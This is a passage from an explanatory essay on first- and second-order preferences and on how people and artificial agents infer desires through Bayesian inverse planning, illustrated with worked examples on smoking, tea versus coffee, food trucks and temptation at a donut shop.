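# Inferring what others want and what they want to want, in people and in artificial agents

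## What it means to want something and to want to want it

A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has two preferences. She would rather smoke than go without, which is a first-order preference because it is about things, acts or outcomes. She would also rather not want to smoke, which is a second-order preference because it is about her own preferences. Some writers call second-order preferences metadesires or meta-preferences.

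People can often tell both what someone wants and what she wants to want. A friend who sees a smoker step outside after dinner concludes that she wants a cigarette. From a sigh or the nicotine gum in her bag, the friend may also conclude that she wishes she didn't. Such conclusions depend on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. Cognitive scientists model this ability as reasoning with probabilities, and engineers face much the same problem when they build systems that learn what their users want. A video service that learns only from clicks cannot tell a contented viewer from one who watches the same videos every night and regrets it.

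### Frankfurt's addicts

The standard account of this distinction comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt observed that many animals want things, and that some even seem to deliberate about how to get them. But he thought only humans can also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, particular desires. He used "want" broadly, so that someone can want a thing without feeling anything about it, without knowing that they want it, or while falsely believing that they don't. He allowed for as much conflict and self-deception about second-order desires as about first-order ones, so a smoker could be wrong both about whether they want to smoke and about whether they want to have that desire.

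Frankfurt used the case of a physician to show that wanting to want something can mean more than one thing. The physician treats drug addicts and believes he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. So he wants to feel a real desire for the drug. But he does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't.

The smoker has both a craving for cigarettes and a desire to abstain, and she also wants the desire to abstain to determine what she does. Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for a wish that a particular desire should be one's will. Second-order volition is a narrower notion than second-order desire because it requires already having the desire in question. Nobody can coherently want the desire to work to be what moves them to their desk unless they already have some desire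 to work. Second-order desire in general has no such requirement, which is why the physician can want a craving that he may not have at all.

Frankfurt then described three addicts with the same physiological condition, none of whom can resist the drug.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything he can think of to overcome it, and always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he has made only the desire to refrain his own. That is why he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his, even though the craving is literally one of his desires.

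The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. He could not stop if he tried, so Frankfurt did not count his will as free. But Frankfurt held that the addict still takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he wants his desire for the drug to move him.

The third addict is what Frankfurt called a wanton. He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, and he may be clever about getting it, but he does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counted very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and added that adults can sometimes act wantonly.

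All three men take the drug. Someone who recorded only that would have the same entry for each of them.

Preferences about preferences can go beyond two levels. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), imagines a smoker named John who would "prefer to prefer not to smoke", and who then asks himself whether that preference matters more to him than smoking. If it does, John has extra reason to join a programme or avoid smoky bars. If smoking matters more, he will probably do neither, and his wish to be different may fade. Stanovich suggests that most people can realistically reach about three levels. Frankfurt thought that such a series can end sooner without being cut off arbitrarily. In his view, a person who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to work has settled the matter, and can properly insist that no question about a third level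 arises. Philosophers dispute whether a higher-order preference deserves any authority over a lower one, but that is a separate question from whether people have both.

### Preferences among preferences

Frankfurt wrote about desires. A desire has a single object, whereas a preference compares two, and the comparison makes the idea easier to write down. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey did so in 1974. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits him with the first formal illustration, which happens to be a heavy smoker. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining, and X ≻ Y for "the smoker prefers X to Y". Then Jeffrey's smoker has these two preferences:

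S ≻ A

(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

In words, he prefers smoking to abstaining, but he would rather have the opposite preference. In Jeffrey's decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preferences hold between propositions. "He prefers smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so it can stand on either side of the preference sign. The two lines don't straightforwardly contradict each other, because the top line ranks two things the smoker might do and the bottom line ranks two preferences he might have.

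It is still somewhat unclear what would satisfy a desire about what one wants. Ji, an economist, reads "preferring a preference" as preferring to behave as if one had it, and separates this from a desire about one's state of mind. Ji's example is a killer who has decided not to kill but might still desire to be without the urge. Similarly, a smoker who has quit may still crave cigarettes every afternoon. She behaves as she preferred to, and she has the will she wanted in Frankfurt's sense, since her desire to abstain wins. But if she wanted to be rid of the craving, she hasn't got that yet. People who say "I wish I didn't want to smoke" may mean any of these three things, and they usually don't specify which.

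A simpler scheme comes from work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what a website shows each user. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) sorts preferences by whether a person likes a thing and whether they like having that preference. The film and exercise examples below come from the paper, and the runner and the former smoker were added to fill the remaining cells.

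| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes having that attitude | Righteous pleasure: a runner enjoys her morning run and is glad to be someone who does | Righteous hatred: a former smoker finds the smell of smoke disgusting and is glad of it |
| Dislikes having that attitude | Guilty pleasure: someone enjoys a film and wishes they didn't | Guilty hatred: someone dislikes exercise and dislikes that about themselves |

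In the table, the smoker's cigarettes and the unwilling addict's drug are guilty pleasures, while the willing addict's drug is a righteous pleasure. The wanton doesn't fit in any cell, because both rows assume that the person has some attitude to their own tastes. The table also leaves out how much the person minds a taste. Someone may be embarrassed by their fondness for bad films and still be content to watch another one tonight.

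### What second-order preferences are not

Psychologists also use "second-order" in a sense unrelated to endorsing one's desires. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) defines second-order theory of mind as the ability to infer one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. In its experiment, people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner estimated what its teacher thought it knew, and when that estimate differed from its actual knowledge, it displayed a message telling the teacher which possibilities were still open. The smoker's husband uses second-order theory of mind if he infers that she thinks he hasn't noticed the smell on her coat. If he infers that she wishes she didn't want to smoke, he needs only first-order theory of mind, because he is inferring her state of mind and not what she thinks about his.

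Long-term goals are harder to distinguish from second-order preferences because they are often the reason people have such preferences. The smoker may want to lose her craving because she wants healthy lungs, but wanting healthy lungs is itself a first-order preference. Ji reports an argument by the philosopher Alfred Mele that a person who resists a piece of cake need not have any higher-order desire, since the resistance may just be the outcome of a conflict between two first-order desires. A dieter can refuse a slice and still be happy to be someone who loves cake. A preference about which of the two desires should win would be second-order. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They describe self-regulation as putting long-term goals ahead of short-term pleasure, and reserve "meta-preference" for people's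 preferences about which should prevail and what should be sacrificed for it.

A second-order preference is sometimes close to a moral judgment, as in Franklin and colleagues' example of people who harbour racist or sexist instincts and desire not to have them. But Frankfurt said explicitly that a second-order volition need not express a moral stance, and that a person may form one capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. The smoker may want to lose her craving because it is expensive or makes her late for films. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists an addict, a malevolent person, an idler and a daydreamer, each of whom would prefer not to have the preference they have, and only the malevolent person's complaint has to be a moral one. People can also hold a moral belief without the corresponding second-order preference, as when someone thinks it wrong to eat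 meat but has no wish to lose the taste for it.

Finally, second-order preferences can be confused with preferences about how one's tastes change. Ashton and Franklin discuss two sorts. The first concerns what a person's tastes will be in future. One of the two writers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to come to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. They concede that this differs only slightly from a second-order preference, but a person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to be free of it later. The second sort concerns the cause of the change. A smoker might be glad to lose her craving through a course she signed up for, but furious to learn that her husband had removed it by slipping something into her coffee. Both would satisfy her second-order preference not to crave cigarettes, but she objects to the second method.

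### Reasoning about a mind with probabilities

Nobody can see a preference directly, so an observer has to infer it from evidence that fits several explanations. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, gives a way to do this. The prior is how probable a hypothesis is before the evidence comes in, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The observer multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Each rescaled result is a posterior, the probability of that hypothesis given the evidence.

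Suppose an observer has a new colleague in an office where one person in five smokes. Before she has seen him do anything, she can only treat him as a random draw from the people there, so her prior that he wants cigarettes is 20%. After lunch he stands outside in the rain for five minutes. If a smoker would do that on 60% of wet days and a non-smoker on 10%, multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "smoker" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "non-smoker". The posterior that he smokes is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60%. If he does it again the next day, 60% becomes the new prior, and the same calculation gives 90%.

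Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, use this cycle to model how people learn what others value, with each posterior becoming the prior for the next observation. Their participants watched someone choose between two ways of allocating payoffs to two people. A single choice rarely identifies the motive, because the same choice can come from generosity, guilt, indifference or a wish to come out ahead. Stanley and colleagues offer the model as a description of the problem an observer has to solve, not as a claim that the brain multiplies probabilities. Real observers may reach similar answers by rougher methods.

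The same arithmetic applies to second-order preferences, but the rainy lunch breaks are not much help here. Suppose the observer is now sure that her colleague smokes, and thinks he is equally likely to be a willing or an unwilling smoker. If both would go out in the rain equally often, the likelihoods are equal and the odds stay even however many trips she sees. She needs evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than the other. For example, she might see him hand his cigarettes to a friend and ask the friend not to return them, which an unwilling smoker is much more likely to do.

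So what he wants and whether he endorses wanting it are separate questions for her. She can be 90% sure of the answer to one and have learned nothing about the other. He may also neither endorse nor reject the want because, like Frankfurt's wanton, he has never considered the question.

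## Inferring what someone wants from what they choose

In the office example, the observer knew that a smoker would stand in the rain on 60% of wet days and a non-smoker on 10%. Real observers rarely have figures like these, but they can often estimate them by asking what someone with a given preference would do if they were reasonably good at getting what they want.

Cognitive scientists use the term inverse planning for inferring what someone wants from what she does. When a person plans, she works out what to do from what she wants. An observer reverses this process by working out which wants would have led her to act as she did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the problem to vision, in which the eye and brain have to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what a graphics program does. Just as many scenes could produce the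 same image, many wants could produce the same act, so the observer needs prior knowledge as well as evidence. Engineers call a closely related method inverse reinforcement learning.

### The steps

The observer begins with a list of candidate preferences and a prior probability for each. She can only infer preferences that are on the list. If it contains only "prefers coffee" and "prefers tea", she will never infer "prefers coffee and wishes not to", however long she watches.

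For each candidate preference, she then works out how good each available action would be for someone who had it. The usual measure is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome to the person, weighted by its probability, minus the effort, time or money the action takes. If the action is one step in a longer sequence, its expected utility also includes the value of the best the person could do from there.

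Next she converts utilities into probabilities. People don't always take the best option, because they get distracted, misjudge things, or have reasons that the observer doesn't know about. The softmax choice rule allows for this:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of a)

To calculate the probability that a person picks an option, an observer multiplies the option's expected utility by α, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The parameter α sets how reliably the person picks better options. When α is zero, every option is equally likely, so the person's choices reveal nothing about what they want. As α rises, they pick the best option more consistently. Only the differences between utilities affect the probabilities. With two options and α at 1, a person takes the better one 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, 88% if it is better by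 two, and 98% if it is better by four. Some writers use β instead of α, and economists call this formula the logit model.

Finally, the person acts, and the observer applies Bayes' rule as before. The likelihood is the probability that the softmax rule gave to that act. The observer repeats this update after each further act.

### Tea within reach and coffee on a high shelf

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen (2024) describe a woman, Janice, who takes tea when the coffee is on a high shelf. She may prefer tea, or she may not want to climb to get the coffee.

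This example uses invented numbers to show how much an observer can conclude. Climbing lowers Janice's utility by 2 units. She values coffee at 3 and tea at 1 if she is a coffee-lover, and coffee at 1 and tea at 3 if she is a tea-lover. The observer thinks the two are equally likely, and α is 1.

| | Utility of taking tea | Utility of climbing for coffee | Probability of taking tea | Probability of climbing |
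| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee-lover | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Tea-lover | 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

For a coffee-lover, the effort of the climb exactly offsets her preference for coffee, so she chooses each drink half the time. A tea-lover almost always chooses the tea.

Suppose Janice takes tea. The observer multiplies each prior by the likelihood of that choice, which gives 0.5 × 0.982 = 0.491 for "tea-lover" and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "coffee-lover". The posterior for "tea-lover" is 0.491 / 0.741, or about 0.66, which isn't much higher than the prior of 0.5. If she climbs for the coffee instead, the products are 0.25 for "coffee-lover" and 0.009 for "tea-lover", and the posterior for "coffee-lover" is about 0.97.

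The climb is more informative because it has fewer plausible explanations. A tea-lover would take the tea, but so would a coffee-lover half the time. A tea-lover would climb past her favourite drink only by mistake, and the softmax rule makes such a large mistake very rare. With these numbers, the observer would have to see Janice take tea on five mornings to be as sure that she loves tea as they would be that she loves coffee after one climb. Making Janice more reliable wouldn't make taking the tea much more informative. A coffee-lover is indifferent between the two options whatever α is, so seeing Janice take tea once can never raise the probability that she is a tea-lover above two-thirds.

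Effort is informative only when the person could have avoided it. If both jars were on the high shelf, Janice would have to climb for either drink, so choosing coffee would raise the probability that she is a coffee-lover to 0.88, the same as if both jars were on the counter.

The observer can also change her mind. If Janice takes tea on Monday, the probability that she is a tea-lover is 0.66. On Tuesday somebody has moved the coffee down beside the tea, and she takes coffee. The probability that she is a coffee-lover is now 0.79, and it seems more likely that she chose tea on Monday because she was reluctant to climb.

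Zhang and colleagues tested whether people revise their views in this way. Ten participants watched eight robots, each in a series of five pictures, travel to a red or a blue charging station. They knew that each robot preferred one station but also wanted to save energy, so it might settle for the nearer one. For five of the robots, the early pictures pointed to one station and the later ones to the other. The model accounted for 78% of the variation in the average ratings without being fitted to them. People's ratings tended to move further towards one station or the other than the model's estimates did. Ten is a small sample, but Zhang and colleagues argue that more participants would probably not have changed the result because these ten largely agreed.

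### When the cost is unknown too

The observer in the tea example knew exactly how much Janice minded climbing, but observers usually have to infer that too. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that from an early age, people assume others act to maximise utility, meaning the rewards of an action minus its costs. An observer who reasons this way treats each action as evidence about both its rewards and its costs.

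Suppose climbing is equally likely to lower Janice's utility by 2 units or not at all. There are now four possibilities, since she may love either coffee or tea and may or may not mind climbing. If she takes the tea, the probability that she loves tea rises to 75% and the probability that she minds climbing rises to 60%. If she climbs for coffee, the probability that she loves coffee rises to 91% and the probability that she minds climbing falls to 34%. The observer is less sure that she loves coffee than in the earlier example, because she may not mind climbing.

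*The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* reports a test in which people judged agents moving through scenes with several sources of cost and reward. A model that inferred costs and rewards together matched people's judgements better than one that inferred only the agent's goal. There is some evidence that people expect agents to act efficiently from early in life. Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months saw simple shapes move towards a goal and expected them to keep taking the most efficient route when the surroundings changed.

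### Guessing a goal from a path

Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns, and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Each explanation corresponds to a different set of possible goals, and the researchers built a model for each.

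Sixteen people from MIT watched a dot, which the instructions described as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Every step carried a penalty, so an efficient alien would take the shortest path.

The model has to account for what the alien could have done instead, as one comparison shows. When a solid wall stood in the way, an alien going round its end might have been heading for either of two goals on the far side, A at the top or B at the bottom. When the wall had a gap, the same movement made people doubt that the alien was heading for B, because it could have reached B sooner through the gap.

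In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

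| Model of the alien's goals | Goal during the journey | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the last step pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The bottom row is a rule of thumb that uses only the alien's latest move. In the first experiment it did almost as well as the best model, because an alien is usually just walking towards what it wants. It did worse than that model on a small set of clips where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier route was not. In those clips, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because the alien had gone round the wall, whereas under the rule of thumb the two were about equally likely.

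The third experiment separates the models more clearly. When an alien repeatedly took a detour through the same square, people concluded that it meant to stop there, and became more confident if it did so from several starting points. Only the model that included stops on the way could reproduce this. But no single model did best in all three tasks, so the results support the idea that people reason backwards from plans more strongly than they support any particular list of goals people consider.

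### Inferring beliefs and desires together

The aliens could see their entire mazes, but people often act on false beliefs. An observer who ignores this will misread what they want.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied such inferences with a scenario about food trucks. A student leaves his office to get lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

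The researchers' model considers combinations of preferences and initial beliefs. For each combination, it computes how the student would update his beliefs as new things came into view, and which way he would then walk, given a small penalty per step and the softmax rule. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he wanted something else and thought it might be round the corner. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, which rules out Lebanese food as what he wanted.

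Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the path of someone looking for lunch among three food carts. These participants knew which carts he preferred and that his two favourites might be closed. They had to work out where each cart stood.

The researchers compared the full model with three simpler models. One assumed that the agent always knew where everything was, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third left out mental states and predicted people's ratings from features of the agent's movement, such as whether he was moving towards a truck.

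| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts stood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Taking false beliefs out of the model made it worse at predicting judgements of desire as well as belief. An agent who knew there was no Mexican truck would have no reason to look behind the building, so a model without false beliefs can't explain the detour.

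The movement cues predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, although the researchers had to fit five separate weights to those ratings, and the resulting predictions mostly fell into two clumps. On desires, the full model's success came almost entirely from distinguishing seven broad kinds of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within each kind, its predictions about small differences in the layout were essentially unrelated to people's ratings. So people distinguished the broad kinds of scenario much as the model did, but there is little sign that they calculated what a few extra steps implied about his tastes.

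In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, an earlier report of the first experiment, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) mention that many participants had trouble with the trials that stopped partway along the path. The researchers also analysed five scenarios separately because the student took a route that no combination of beliefs and desires could justify. People see others do inexplicable things quite often, and the correlations don't show how well the model would handle those cases.

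### Choosing between bags of sweets

Observers also learn what people like from choices that involve no movement. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students at Carnegie Mellon University a set of 47 cards. Half of the students saw cards that each showed the bags of sweets someone had been offered and the bag they chose. These students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, X. The other half saw choices between sets of electric shocks, and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person tolerated shock X well.

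The model adds up the utilities of the items in each bag and applies the softmax rule. It ranks a card highly if someone passed over four bags, each with a different single sweet, to take a bag with only X. It ranks a card low if someone took X and three other sweets over a single sweet, since almost anyone would do that. The model's ranking of the sweets cards correlated at 0.98 with people's average ranking. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the model estimated how tolerable X was in itself, and 0.93 when it estimated the chance that X was the most tolerable shock.

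Jern and colleagues also tested each half of the calculation separately. One version used only the probability of the choice if the person liked X best. Its correlation with people's ranking of the sweets was −0.51, so it tended to reverse their order. In one of the paper's worked examples, someone who likes X best has a 59% chance of choosing it over one other sweet and a 42% chance of choosing it over two. This measure alone would count the choice over one sweet as the stronger evidence, when it is the weaker. Another version used only how surprising the choice was, and its correlation was 0.74. It overrated cards on which every bag contained X, where the choice might be surprising but could reveal nothing about X. An observer needs both halves, because a choice is evidence for a preference when the preference makes that choice much more likely than it would otherwise have been.

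People's judgments departed from the model in places. According to the model, a person who was offered only one bag reveals as little about X as a person whose bags all contained it. Participants ranked the single-bag cards lower, perhaps because those cards so obviously involved no choice. They also agreed with one another less about shocks than about sweets. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others to always choose the best option, which supports the softmax rule over a model of perfect choosers.

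### Desires with several parts

Wanting lunch from a particular food truck is a simple desire, which a student satisfies by getting to that truck. Wanting breakfast is more complicated, because someone might want either coffee with milk or just tea, followed by a scone.

Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, extended inverse planning to compound desires by combining simple goals with "and", "or" and "then". Because this allows infinitely many desires, the model gives longer ones a lower prior. For each desire, it computes the different ways to satisfy it and assumes that the person usually picks one with high utility and carries it out efficiently.

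Someone who visits place A and then place C may have wanted "A then C", or "A and C" in either order. If both orders are equally convenient, someone who doesn't care about the order would visit A first only about half the time, whereas someone who wants A first would nearly always do so. The route therefore favours "A then C". The desire "A or B, then C" also fits, but it is longer and has a lower prior probability. Participants made the same judgement, and became more confident that the order mattered when they saw the person repeat the route on a second day.

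Across 19 trials with 33 participants, the model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.92. A version that checked only whether the route satisfied each desire, and preferred shorter ones, reached 0.80. However, participants rated only the three desires the full model ranked highest on each trial, so the experiment could not reveal desires that people would have thought of themselves but the model ranked low.

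Even these richer desires are all first-order. "And", "or" and "then" can combine a desire for coffee with a desire for a scone, but they can't express a wish to stop wanting the scone. In the food-truck paper, Baker and colleagues leave open whether their model could extend to beliefs and desires about other beliefs and desires.

### Do people think that wishes colour beliefs?

The food-truck model assumes that the student's beliefs depend only on what he has seen and what he already knew, so how much he wants Mexican food doesn't affect how likely he thinks it is that the truck has come. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman (2017), in *So Good It Has to Be True*, tested whether people make the same assumption about others.

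Forty participants watched a character called Josh play a game in which a marble bounced off pegs into one of two bins. A spinning wheel decided whether Josh would win or lose a dollar if the marble landed in a particular bin. Participants estimated how likely Josh thought that outcome was. They expected him to think it more likely when he would win money, and less likely when he would lose it, than when no money was at stake. Participants therefore attributed wishful thinking to Josh, but when another 40 people played the game themselves, the money had no detectable effect on their own estimates. Other researchers have reported wishful thinking among sports fans, investors and voters, though some dispute the evidence.

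In a second experiment, 120 participants read about a student who had seen two college football teams play each other ten times and then bet £100 on one of them. Participants thought the team he bet on had the best chance of winning when he supported the other side, a lower chance when he supported neither, and the lowest when he supported the team he bet on. They seem to have reasoned that a fan needs less evidence to bet on his own team and a lot to bet against it. If fans are less biased than people suppose, an observer who discounts their opinions loses useful information.

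Observers may also overestimate how sensibly others act. Baker and colleagues point out that psychologists have often found people failing to maximise expected utility. They suggest that people may plan a walk to lunch well, and that observers then expect equally good planning in areas where people plan less well. The softmax rule allows for occasional slips but treats them as random, whereas some people act against their own aims systematically, as when they give in to temptation. If Janice had resolved to give up coffee and climbed for it anyway, the calculation would still put "coffee-lover" at 0.97, the same as if she had never thought of giving it up.

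## Inferring preferences from people who give in to temptation

The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but someone who follows it never chooses the worse of two options more than half the time. An observer who relies on the rule must therefore conclude that a woman who smokes on most evenings prefers smoking. Suppose he starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer smoking or abstaining, in either case by one unit of utility. With α at 1, she would smoke on 73% of evenings if she preferred smoking and on 27% if she preferred abstaining. If she smokes on seven evenings out of ten, the odds that she prefers smoking are about 55 to 1. If she smokes at the same rate for 100 evenings, the odds exceed 10¹⁷ to 1. These odds would be the same if she regretted every cigarette, because the observer calculates them only from her choices.

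*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the example of a smoker who wants to quit to point out that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still get her values wrong. Her mistakes aren't random, because she nearly always errs towards smoking.

An observer could try to fix this by estimating how noisy the person's choices are. In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), this improved inferences about people who neglected the future, but not about people who were too optimistic. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that the expected error from overlooking short-sightedness is at most proportional to how short-sighted the person is, so a mild bias does limited harm. But the smoker lapses on most evenings, and no value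 of α makes the worse of two options the more frequent choice.

### Rewards that are close at hand

Evans and colleagues replace some of the noise with hyperbolic discounting, in which people value rewards much more when they are immediate. A reward at delay d counts for its full value multiplied by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Take k as 1 and measure delay in days. Then $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow counts as only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, $100 after 30 days counts as 3.23 and $110 after 31 days as 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she takes the $100 after all.

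Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for each day of delay. Someone who discounts like this never changes her mind just because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that no other form of discounting has this property.

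They also give an example in which someone can buy a gym membership and then either exercise or go home. The membership has a utility of −1, exercising has −16, and the benefit afterwards has 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

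Her behavior depends on how she handles this change. A naive agent doesn't foresee it, so she buys the membership and never exercises. A sophisticated agent foresees it and doesn't buy one. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, who sticks to her original plan and exercises. All three have the same utilities and the same k.

### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues set their main example in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut shops. Alice and Beth both prefer the cafe. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route, which passes the further donut shop, and she stops there for a donut. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe.

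Agents in the model still choose by the softmax rule, but the expected utility (EU) of action a in situation s now depends on the delay d:

EU(a, s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected EU of the next action, at delay d + 1

U(s, a) is the utility of the action, and d is 0 when the agent acts. To work out the expected EU of her next action, she has to predict what that action will be. The equations for naive and sophisticated agents differ only in the delay used for this prediction. A naive agent uses d + 1, as though she will still weigh the donut from a distance when she is standing outside the shop. A sophisticated agent uses 0, which is what the delay will be by then.

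Some invented numbers help explain how the routes come about. In this example, a donut is worth 6, the cafe is worth 12, k is 1, and delay is counted in steps. There is no softmax noise, so each agent chooses whatever she values most.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value outside the further donut shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 1.2 | |
| Further donut shop | 5 | 1.0 | 6 |
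| Cafe by the short route | 7 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Cafe by the long route | 8 | 1.33 | |

Alice sets off for the cafe by the short route because that plan has the highest value at the start, 1.5. Outside the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 to her and the cafe 4, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth 1.0 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. Foresight doesn't always make people behave better, though. If the long route were closed, Beth would expect to end up with a donut anyway and would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

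### Inferring the preference from the route

In the model of Evans and colleagues, an observer sees only the agent's route and has to infer five things together: the utilities, the agent's beliefs about which places are open, k, α, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. He starts with a uniform prior over a limited range for each and, as in the food-truck model, weighs every combination by how well it explains the route. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so the model can represent a donut that is delicious now and unpleasant later.

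Alice's route makes little sense for an agent without the bias. If she wanted a donut, there was an identical shop closer to where she started, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. So either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she wouldn't have headed for the cafe. But she can't value it so much more that she could have walked past the shop. Given the numbers in the table, the cafe's value to her is between 9.6 and 18. Beth's route implies a value between 10.8 and 18. The upper limit is 18 because above that she could have trusted herself on the short route.

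False beliefs make Beth's route harder to interpret. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing that, and gone on to the cafe when she found the door locked. The observer has to consider both explanations, so her route is weaker evidence that she was tempted by donuts.

The model can also favour an option that the agent chooses less often. Evans and colleagues consider an agent who goes twice to a branch of the donut chain and once, by Beth's long route, to the cafe. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) that she prefers the cafe. Without time inconsistency, the model favours the donuts and can explain the cafe trip only as noise.

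This happens because the likelihood depends on how she got to each place as well as on where she ended up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a donut-lover would make each donut trip 90% of the time but take the long route to the cafe only 5% of the time. A cafe-lover who is prone to temptation would make each donut trip 50% of the time and the long cafe trip 25% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.041 for the donut-lover and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.063 for the cafe-lover. With equal priors, the probability that she prefers the cafe is about 61%. If a donut-lover would take the long route only 1% of the time, that probability rises to 89%. The actual model behaves similarly, and its estimate rises above 0.59 as the prior probability of high noise falls.

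At 0.59, the observer is still nearly undecided, but he no longer favors the wrong answer by 55 to 1, as he did with the smoker.

Procrastination raises a similar problem. In slides about the work, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises a friend comments on a paper, then puts it off every day until the deadline. Someone who planned well would either do the work promptly or never promise, because each day of delay leaves them slightly worse off. An observer who assumes good planning therefore concludes that this person's choices are very noisy and that they care little about helping. If the observer allows for discounting, the inferred value of helping is still fairly low, but higher than before, because steep discounting could explain the delay.

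### What people concluded from the same routes

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people reason like this.

In the first, 120 participants saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice and knew that she had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice's route and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety, preferring donuts or liking a long walk. However, the earlier trips had suggested that the agent preferred the cafe. Participants also didn't come up with the explanations themselves, although the researchers had taken the ones provided from what people wrote in a pilot study.

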